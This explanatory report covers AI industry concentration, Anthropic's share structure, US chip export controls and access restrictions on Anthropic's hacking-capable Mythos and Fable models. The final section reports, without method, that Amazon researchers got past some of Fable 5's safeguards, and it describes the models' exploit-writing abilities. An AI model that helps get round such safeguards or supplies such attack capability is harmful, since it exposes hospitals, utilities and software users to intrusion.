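Developers also benefited. Some received much larger discounts than cloud companies advertise, as well as help from the cloud companies' engineers. At least one company in the study believed that only a few developers could improve on the best models of the time, and that partnerships were an important way to get enough compute. Without the partnerships, there might have been fewer independent developers. The FTC's staff did not judge whether any of the deals were illegal.

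The ties have since become much larger and less exclusive. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The next month Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing a year later disclosed $417 billion in future leases of compute and infrastructure. That is about six years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

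Contracts of this size also make the supplier dependent on the customer. A cloud company that builds data centres for Anthropic can easily threaten it while other customers are waiting for chips, but would struggle to replace Anthropic if demand fell.

### What competition agencies have investigated

Korinek and Vipra describe a burst of official interest in 2023 and 2024. The FTC conducted its study, the European Union examined Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority warned that partnerships could help large companies extend their dominance. The UK authority later decided that none of the three partnerships in the FTC's study qualified for investigation under UK merger rules.

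Merger rules fit these deals poorly because they cover cases where one company gains control or influence over another, usually through shares or board seats. An investor with non-voting shares can still get much of what it wants through a cloud contract. Large companies have also absorbed smaller ones without buying them. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and agreed to a $650 million licensing deal with the company. Amazon and Google made similar deals with the start-ups Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suggest that agencies need stronger powers to act in advance, since nobody can take back business secrets once a buyer has learned them.

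In December 2025 the European Commission opened formal investigations into whether Meta was shutting competing AI assistants out of WhatsApp, and whether Google was using publishers' content for its AI products on unfair terms. Both cases concern power that the companies had before they sold AI. A developer with an excellent model may still struggle if a rival owns the app people would use to reach it.

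### Control inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Amazon and Google helped to finance Anthropic, but their investment gives them almost no say in its formal decisions. The details are in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document that a company files before it sells shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic filed it on 26 October for a proposed listing on the Nasdaq stock exchange. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that there are five classes of shares, of which the public can buy only Class A. These are the four main ones:

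| Class | Main holders | Power | What ends or changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything, including the directors whom the trust does not choose | Ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained in that company for 90 days |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No expiry date |
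| A | The public and the co-founders | At most 49.9% of the vote | New shares dilute existing Class A holders but not Class F |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | No vote, unless the law requires one | Becomes Class A if sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

The seven co-founders' share of the votes far exceeds their financial stake. Each has about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic gave its charitable fund 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, so there must be roughly 17 billion shares. The co-founders therefore own about a tenth of the company together. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but would not reduce the 50.1% vote.

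Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that the company still considers Mann a co-founder although he has no part in the controlling vote. None of the seven founders who share that vote can use it alone. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, explains that if most of them cannot agree, the share's votes are generally cast in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The number needed for a majority falls as founders leave, so if only three remained, two of them could direct more than half of the company's general vote.

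The trust is the main formal check on the founders. Four of its five seats were filled in October 2026, by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. The trustees receive no profits through the trust's share. They have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they cannot order the company to delay a model, but they can choose directors who might do so.

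Outsiders have found it hard to tell how secure the trust's own position is. Three weeks before the filing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out that the agreement governing the trust was not public. The company's certificate of incorporation gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, so any such mechanism had to be in that agreement. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust could restrain a chief executive who had lost the support of colleagues, but not a united company. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic only after enough founders leave.

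OpenAI also put a body with a public mission above its investors. It began as a non-profit and later created a company to raise money for compute. In October 2025 it reorganised that company, leaving the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with a stake of about 26% and Microsoft with about 27%. The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, whereas Anthropic's trust elects only a majority. OpenAI's founders have no equivalent of the Class F share. But largely the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company after the reorganisation, which limited the foundation's independence.

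At both companies, investors who want quicker profits cannot easily vote out the leaders. This could make it easier for the leaders to hold back a dangerous model, but it would also protect them if they used a model for their own ends. Founder control is common in the industry, since 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. But the scale of what might depend on such a small group's judgment is new.

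### From wages to profits

Ownership of AI companies would matter more if AI replaced a lot of human work. Suppose an employer replaces a worker earning $60,000 a year with an AI system that can do the job with $6,000 of computing. The worker loses the salary, and competition between AI developers affects who gets the $54,000 difference. If several developers offer equally good systems, competition pushes the price towards $6,000. The employer then keeps most of the difference, or passes it on to customers if it has strong competitors. If only one developer has a good enough system, it can charge almost $60,000 and keep nearly all of the difference.

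People who keep their jobs can lose out too. An employer who could buy a substitute for $6,000 has little reason to agree to a pay rise. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* adds that employers may come to depend on AI suppliers, whose licensing terms can reduce their profits.

Better technology does not automatically lead to any of this. If AI does only part of a job, it can make the person who does the rest more valuable, and lower prices can increase demand for the product. The same article reviews research on industrial robots, which found different effects in different countries. In the United States, areas more exposed to robots lost jobs and wages. German manufacturing also lost jobs, but total local employment did not fall comparably, because services grew and fewer young people entered manufacturing. In Japan, cheaper robots led firms to expand so much that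 employment rose.

Early findings on generative AI resemble the German case. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a 13% relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The same year, the Budget Lab at Yale University found no discernible disruption across the US labour market. Both findings can be right if employers stop hiring beginners before they dismiss anyone. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so these results are weak evidence of how much work they could replace now. Job counts can also miss a shift in income, since wages may stagnate while employment holds steady and profits rise sharply.

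Many experts consider this kind of shift dangerous. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025, over three rounds in which they could read each other's reasoning and change their answers. They ranked "power centralization" fourth for expected severity over the next five years, behind dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks. It was also one of five risks that they gave more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical precautions.

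That result is weaker evidence about tyranny than it may appear, because the category includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as concentrated power. The study's examples of catastrophe range from a financial loss of more than $100 billion to global democratic collapse. An expert worried mainly about lost income and another worried about dictatorship could therefore give the same answer. The researchers treat the percentages as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies.

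### Why the market might stay competitive

The best evidence against lasting dominance is how quickly others caught up with OpenAI. Its GPT-4 model had a clear lead in September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft. By November 2024, 16 organisations had models that scored higher than the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking based on users' choices between two anonymous answers.

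The gaps at the top were also small. The ranking used the Elo system from chess, which turns a difference in scores, Δ, into the chance that users prefer the higher-rated model:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, which means users would prefer its answer about 55% of the time and a customer who switched would hardly notice the difference. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months, and many observers thought the leading developers were barely covering their running costs.

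Newcomers could also move fast, as Elon Musk's xAI did when it reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. But this shows only that the market was open to someone with enormous amounts of money. Copying is a cheaper way to enter. If a follower can spend $1 billion to match most of what the leader built for $10 billion, it needs to sell only a tenth as much to reach the same average cost.

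Switching between AI suppliers still seems fairly easy in 2026. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly to users' dislike of several of its models and to an impressive model from OpenAI. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11%, which is healthy but lower than one would expect from a company that can charge what it likes. Large organisations may be slower to switch once they have fitted their data, security checks and staff training to one supplier. Korinek and Vipra also think that habit protects popular products.

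Very strong competition is also a problem, because if rivals push the price down to the running cost, nobody recovers the fixed cost. In the earlier example, a firm that sells at $1 loses its entire $10 billion however many customers it has. Investors will accept such losses only while they expect large profits later. Korinek and Vipra compare this with the early internet platforms, many of which lost money for years until a few survivors could charge monopoly prices.

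*How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) warns that a collapse like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. In such a collapse, Google and Microsoft could pay for AI out of their other businesses, while a developer that earns money only from AI would still owe rent on its data centres. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, by Mowshowitz's count, so it could survive a bad year or two, but smaller developers might not. One cloud company noted in internal documents that it could reuse the capacity if its partner failed.

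A crash could also help newcomers, because cheap second-hand chips and idle data centres would lower the cost of entry if their owners were willing to sell or rent them to competitors. Much of the infrastructure built during the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s remained useful after the boom collapsed.

### Four markets that could emerge

Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, reduces these possibilities to two questions: how interchangeable models become, and how much money it takes to build a competitive one. The answers produce four scenarios:

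| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Cost of entry | Who does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Companies that build and distribute applications |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only general-purpose ones | Low | Companies with valuable data about a particular industry |
| Big AI | No | High | The largest AI companies |

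Gahntz argues that only Big AI would justify the very high valuations of the leading developers, because a developer that faces many equal rivals cannot keep charging much more than its costs. On this view, investors are betting on the scenario in which customers have the least choice. Gahntz works with Mozilla and the Economic Democracy Fund and openly favours a less concentrated industry, but the argument does not depend on that preference.

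In late 2026 the market looks closest to Brent Crude AI, named after a type of oil that is much the same whoever sells it but expensive to extract. Customers can choose among several similar models, while Anthropic's leases show how expensive it is to supply one. AI that speeds up AI research could move the market towards Big AI by giving one developer a lead that others cannot close. Cheaper training could move it towards Generic AI.

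Chip and compute providers do well in all four scenarios. Gahntz therefore recommends measures that would help in most of them, such as making it easier to switch cloud providers, requiring different companies' systems to work together and attaching conditions to public spending on AI. These measures would give a developer more bargaining power against Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They would do much less to reduce its dependence on chip manufacturers, since all the cloud providers rely heavily on the same few.

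## Chip export controls and China's open-weight models

A government with legal authority over the few manufacturers of advanced AI chips can decide which companies and countries get the chips. The United States has used this authority to restrict China's access since 2022. China has responded by restricting exports of gallium and other materials, while its AI companies publish models that anyone can download.

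### How a chokepoint becomes leverage

Companies that trade across borders tend to build networks with a few central hubs, because one hub is cheaper than thousands of separate connections. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that governments can use these hubs to coerce others. One of their main examples is SWIFT, a messaging service based near Brussels that carried payment instructions for about 11,000 financial institutions by 2016.

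A government that can give orders to a hub can collect the information that passes through it, such as who is paying whom. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer could watch everyone. The government can also stop an adversary from using the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

A government with a hub within reach also needs laws and institutions that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States and its allies could read SWIFT's records and cut countries off from it. The United States could also demand data from American internet companies, but it had no legal means of making them shut another country out.

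Other scholars think that dependence usually runs both ways. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected new hubs to appear and one-sided dependence to fade. Farrell and Newman reply that a network is very hard to leave once everyone uses it, though they accept that this may change in the longer term. Before the First World War, for example, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications infrastructure of international trade and planned to use it against its enemies, so Germany developed wireless in response.

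The United States has authority over AI chips even though a Taiwanese company makes most of them. Nvidia is American, and US law also requires licences for some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Licensing produces both effects that Farrell and Newman describe, since the government can refuse a sale and can learn from the application who wants the chips and why.

### US controls since 2022

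The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses sensitive exports for the US Commerce Department, restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. It reinforced those controls a year later, according to its *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme called the AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

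In January 2026 the bureau loosened the controls on China itself. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the bureau began to consider licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Sellers had to certify, among other things, that there were enough chips for the United States.

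All these controls applied to companies that acquired chips, but not to those that rented them. In 2009 the bureau decided that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to export controls, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not import Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in another country, train a model there and download the weights.

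Some Chinese companies may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) reports a dispute over whether companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the necessary licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) maintained in guidance issued on 31 May that sales to any company with a Chinese parent already needed a licence. This left renting as the main legal way to get access to the chips.

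### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closes much of the rental gap. It covers customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide such a customer with a "significant volume" of computing power.

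Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the threshold in H100s is:

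989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The leading developers use far more computing power than this. OpenAI was using more than two thousand times as much at the end of 2025.

A provider cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several linked data centres. It also needs a licence if it buys chips for other customers and later rents them to a Chinese company. Providers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

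The table shows how the rule changes some typical cases:

| Case | Licence needed before? | Licence needed now? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company imports advanced AI chips | Yes | Yes |
| Its Malaysian subsidiary buys them | Yes, according to the bureau | Yes |
| A data centre in Japan acquires 2,000 H100s to rent to it for training a model | No | Yes |
| The same data centre rents them to a Chinese retailer for recommending products | No | No |
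| A Brazilian company buys advanced AI chips for itself | No | Yes |
| An American company buys them for its data centre in Brazil | No | No, if the exporter reports the sale |

The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. This exemption may be hard to police because a chip that ranks videos can often also train a language model.

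Brazil is on the list with Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because the bureau sees a higher risk that chips sent to these countries will reach forbidden users. The bureau also narrowed the ways some foreign chip designers can have advanced chips made without a licence, so that Chinese companies cannot easily replace Nvidia's chips with ones they design themselves and have made in a foreign factory.

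### What the controls have achieved so far

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own about a fourteenth as much AI computing power as the five largest American owners. Nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, but they clearly wanted more than they could get. Even so, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the best closed ones.

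Part of the explanation is that Epoch AI's figure leaves out rented chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions a report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Malaysia for the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Chinese developers have also found cheaper ways to build models, including distilling American ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output.

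Countries with almost equally good models can also differ greatly in what they can do with them. A country with a fourteenth of its rival's hardware might train a model almost as good but run far fewer copies of it. If a state wanted thousands of AI agents to search for software flaws at once, the number of copies could matter as much as the quality of the model.

There has been little time to measure the effects of the November rule. By late November, Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19. The loss of Chinese customers could explain the lower price, but so could weaker demand from anyone else.

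In the clearest delay so far, Z.AI did not release its GLM-5.5 model in November as planned. One of The Business Times' unnamed sources attributed this partly to better safeguards against distillation at American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic introduced those safeguards, not the US government, and the delay began too early for the new rule to be the main cause. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has also had delays.

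Everything else is a forecast. Z.AI's launch could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, usually makes a major release every six months but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The rule may not cut off all of that power, because the bureau will consider applications case by case and smaller rentals remain legal. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) estimates that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

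Doubling the time between releases would less than double a developer's average distance from the frontier. If each new model is four months behind the best American one at release and then falls further behind until its successor arrives, the gap grows to ten months and averages seven with a release every six months, but grows to sixteen and averages ten with a release every twelve. The average would increase by more than these three months if the lack of chips also made each new model worse.

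### China's counter-leverage

Other countries' reliance on China for gallium is closer to ordinary dependence on one supplier than to dependence on a network China controls, but it gives the Chinese government a similar power to refuse supply. In 2023 the government began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, a metal used in fibre-optic cables and infrared equipment. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* notes that the government approved most applications at first. On 3 December 2024, it banned sales of both metals to the United States in principle, along with antimony and superhard materials. According to CSIS, no such rule had previously named the United States as its target.

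After Presidents Trump and Xi met in October 2025, China suspended the ban for a year. It has extended the suspension by only two months, from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027. Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) cites analysts who say this roughly matches the timing of the current trade truce. The announcement came five days after the US rule on data centres took effect, so China did not respond to that rule by letting the ban return, but it can reconsider soon because the extension is short.

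American companies can therefore currently buy gallium and germanium from China, but with restrictions. Mining Technology reported when the suspension began that the metals remained on China's list of dual-use goods, so exporters still had to apply for licences. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that China still bans exports of dual-use goods to US military users or for military purposes.

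The US Geological Survey has estimated that a ban on gallium and germanium could cost the US economy $3.4 billion, with about half of the loss in the semiconductor sector, according to *China lifts export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to US*. That is about 0.01% of yearly US output. The figure may understate the strategic harm, because advanced radar uses gallium and a missing radar part can matter more than its price. Still, the United States could probably develop other sources of gallium well before China could replace both Nvidia's chips and the machines that make them.

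The United States and China each weaken their leverage by using it. Each restriction gives the other side a reason to pay for refineries, stockpiles or chip factories that would otherwise be too expensive. A government that wants leverage in a crisis therefore has some reason not to use it earlier.

### Whether open-weight models disperse power

Someone who has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model can run it without permission from Beijing, Washington or the company that made it. The November rule does not change this. According to Morrison Foerster, it removes a category for AI model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had added to US regulations.

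But running such a model takes hardware. A model with 750 billion parameters, the size of the one Z.AI built its latest release on, takes up about 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, so the model needs at least three of these chips. At $7.19 an hour each, they would cost about $190,000 a year to rent. GLM-5.5, which Z.AI plans to build with 3 trillion parameters, would need at least 11 chips, costing about $690,000 a year.

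A hospital group or a ministry could afford either of these. A government that wanted to serve millions of people would need far more chips, and might have to rent them from American cloud companies or buy them under a US licence.

Users also depend on the developer for new versions. They can fine-tune the copy they have, but few can afford to train its successor. This matters most where people use AI against each other. A bank that protects its software with last year's model may be vulnerable to criminals who have this year's. A Chinese developer can keep its next model closed, and its government could tell it to. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that there is little question that the Communist Party is in command of China's technology companies.

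US controls could slow these new versions as well. If Moonshot takes a year to release its next open model instead of six months, a start-up in Kenya that relies on Moonshot's models has to wait six months longer. So a rule aimed at China's military can make other countries more dependent on American companies, whether or not US officials intend it.

Open-weight models still disperse some power. If an American company overcharges a foreign customer or cuts it off, the customer may switch to a free Chinese model, which weakens the threat of a cut-off. But this protection would fade if the Chinese models stopped improving, and it gives people outside the two countries little say over future models.

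### Military advantage and dependence on one country

The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies its rule mainly on military grounds. It fears that models trained with American chips could help a rival develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, spy through cyberattacks and spread disinformation. Segal describes a Chinese policy of "military-civil fusion", which speeds the transfer of dual-use technologies such as AI to the armed forces. If a Chinese company cannot refuse its government, its private ownership offers little reassurance.

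Regulators cannot tell from a chip whether its user is training a shopping assistant or a tool for finding weaknesses in power grids, and the same model might do both. If they waited for proof of military use, they might act too late. Although they can end a chip rental at any time, they cannot recover the weights of a model the customer has already trained and downloaded.

If AI soon speeds up its own development, a delay of a few months might determine whether a country can defend itself, but the same delay may hardly affect the military balance if armies take years to adopt new systems. The controls may also encourage China to build a chip industry that the United States cannot influence.

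The loosening of export controls in January 2026 makes the military rationale harder to assess. Being willing to sell H200s to China makes sense if the US government wants something to bargain with, but little sense if it wants to deny China advanced computing. Defenders of the policy could answer that limited sales of older chips keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia. But that is an argument for preserving American leverage, which is what worries people who fear concentrated power.

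The same rule gives a few officials wide discretion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) acknowledges that the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The rule took effect on the day of publication, with 60 days for public comment afterwards. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, and the bureau warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions. Malaysia has already planned to warn its data centres about companies on the US blacklist, according to The Business Times.

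Some countries have leverage because the United States needs their cooperation. The Netherlands has ASML, and South Korea has two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory. Segal says India, Japan, the Gulf states and others hope to gain an advantage in some part of the supply chain, or to benefit more from using AI than from inventing it. But Segal doubts that "AI sovereignty", a country's control over the AI it relies on, is realistic for most of them. If the best models keep requiring enormous amounts of computing power and begin to improve themselves, these countries may never catch up.

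The military argument for limiting what Chinese companies can rent is much stronger than the one for treating Brazilian and American companies in Brazil differently. The US government may find it easier to monitor and punish American owners, which would reduce the risk of diversion. But the exemption gives American companies a commercial advantage over local competitors. A Brazilian company that doesn't want to rent from an American one can download a Chinese model for free, but it needs an American licence for the new chips to run it on.

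## Who was allowed to use Claude Mythos and Fable in 2026

Export controls on chips limit who can train and run AI models. In June 2026 the US government also used export law to control who could use two finished models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Since April, Anthropic had already been choosing who could use a closely related model because it was unusually good at hacking, a dual-use capability that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 shared.

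### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. The company said the model was a leap forward in finding software flaws and in writing exploits, the code that uses those flaws to break in. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, work that would take human professionals days.

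Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to defenders first, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in widely used software before attackers had anything similar. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Anthropic handpicked 12 US technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, as an inner circle. Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organisations, which it did not name.

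In April Anthropic planned to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, but the White House objected on grounds of security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials thought Anthropic had less compute than its competitors. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* lists the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, among the existing users, so the government was already using the limited capacity that the companies would have shared.

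On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations, after several weeks of work with the government and others. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives some idea of how it chose them. They were based in more than 15 countries, and many worked in industries such as power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

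Counting the people at risk makes sense for software that much of the world shares, but it favours large suppliers. The electricity grid of a country with five million people would rank low, even if those people badly needed it.

### What defenders found and fixed

Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them severe.

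Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and whose maintainers are often volunteers. The number of severe flaws fell sharply at each step between discovery and repair:

| Step | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic checked them | 1,752 |
| They proved to be real | 1,587 |
| They proved to be real and severe | 1,094 |
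| Anthropic reported them to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers fixed them | 75 |

The last two rows include some flaws that nobody had checked first, because some maintainers asked for the raw reports. If the unchecked flaws were real and severe as often as the checked ones, about 62% of the original 6,202, or nearly 3,900, would be real and severe.

Maintainers had fixed only 14% of the severe flaws Anthropic had reported to them, partly because developers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. But a severe flaw also took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

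Companies repairing their own code moved faster. Customers of Anthropic's security product fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale. Some of these flaws may have been minor, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that wider access increases the number of people fixing flaws as well as the number of flaws found, because each company brings its own engineers.

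Nearly all these figures come from Anthropic, which had an incentive to present the programme as a success. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides a partial check by counting severe flaws publicly recorded for 21 notable organisations. The total was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May.

### How far ahead the model was

Epoch AI combined about 15 tests of hacking skill into one index and drew a trend line through models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview's score in April was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

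OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead of the trend. The gap between it and Mythos Preview was therefore about four months of ordinary progress. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview and partly because both scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

The tests mostly measure how well a model writes exploits. Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the surge in discoveries might reflect increased spending on the search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in their code and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence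 that it was better than the earlier tools.

The start-up AISLE went further and reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. AISLE sells AI security tools, so it benefits if customers think they can do without Mythos. Recognising a known flaw is also easier than finding it in a large program without a hint. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's main advantage in this work was that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. That still matters when progress is limited by how much people can check.

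How long the lead lasted depends on what counts as a comparable model. Anthropic released a version with safeguards to the public after nine weeks. OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, 11 weeks after Mythos Preview. DW reports that the US government had asked OpenAI to restrict the model to vetted partners, which suggests that officials considered it comparable to Mythos Preview. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to 12 months.

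For a hospital worried about extortionists, however, the important date is when attackers get a model like this without safeguards. The most obvious way for them to get one is through an open-weight release. In July AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four or five months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months in its 2025 tests.

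An open-weight match for Mythos Preview would have been due in August or September 2026 if the shorter lag held, or between October 2026 and February 2027 if the longer one did. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jump. Still, these figures suggest that defenders could count on a head start of only months.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Fable 5 was for the public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to also block many harmless requests, to leave a margin for error. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, offered to a small number of Glasswing partners.

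*A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told senior officials two days later that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The next day, Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model anywhere in the world.

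Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older public models stayed available. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some Glasswing members also kept Mythos Preview. Epoch AI assessed Mythos 5 as only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Those members, which Anthropic had picked in the spring, therefore kept most of the hacking capability in dispute, while the public lost access to a model designed not to provide it.

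### How using a model could count as an export

US export law covers technology as well as goods. If a company in California shows a controlled design to a Canadian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to Canada, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The rule does not apply to sharing with US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

The Commerce Department usually sets export controls through public rules, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter saying that certain transactions now need a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

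*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. The first lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm considers it unprecedented to use these provisions against every foreigner in the world.

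The legal argument is weakest on whether a user receives any technology. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. An Anthropic engineer who works directly with the model's weights probably receives technology, but a customer who types a question gets only an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that as a release of the model.

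The department had long treated both remote use of software and the renting of chips as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked this power.

The government could reply that someone with enough access could distil the model, so access might amount to a slow release of the technology. But the law exempts the machine-readable form of ordinary programs from the deemed-export rule, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The government could also reply that particular answers might themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. This would more easily justify blocking those answers than banning a Canadian from using the model to edit a letter.

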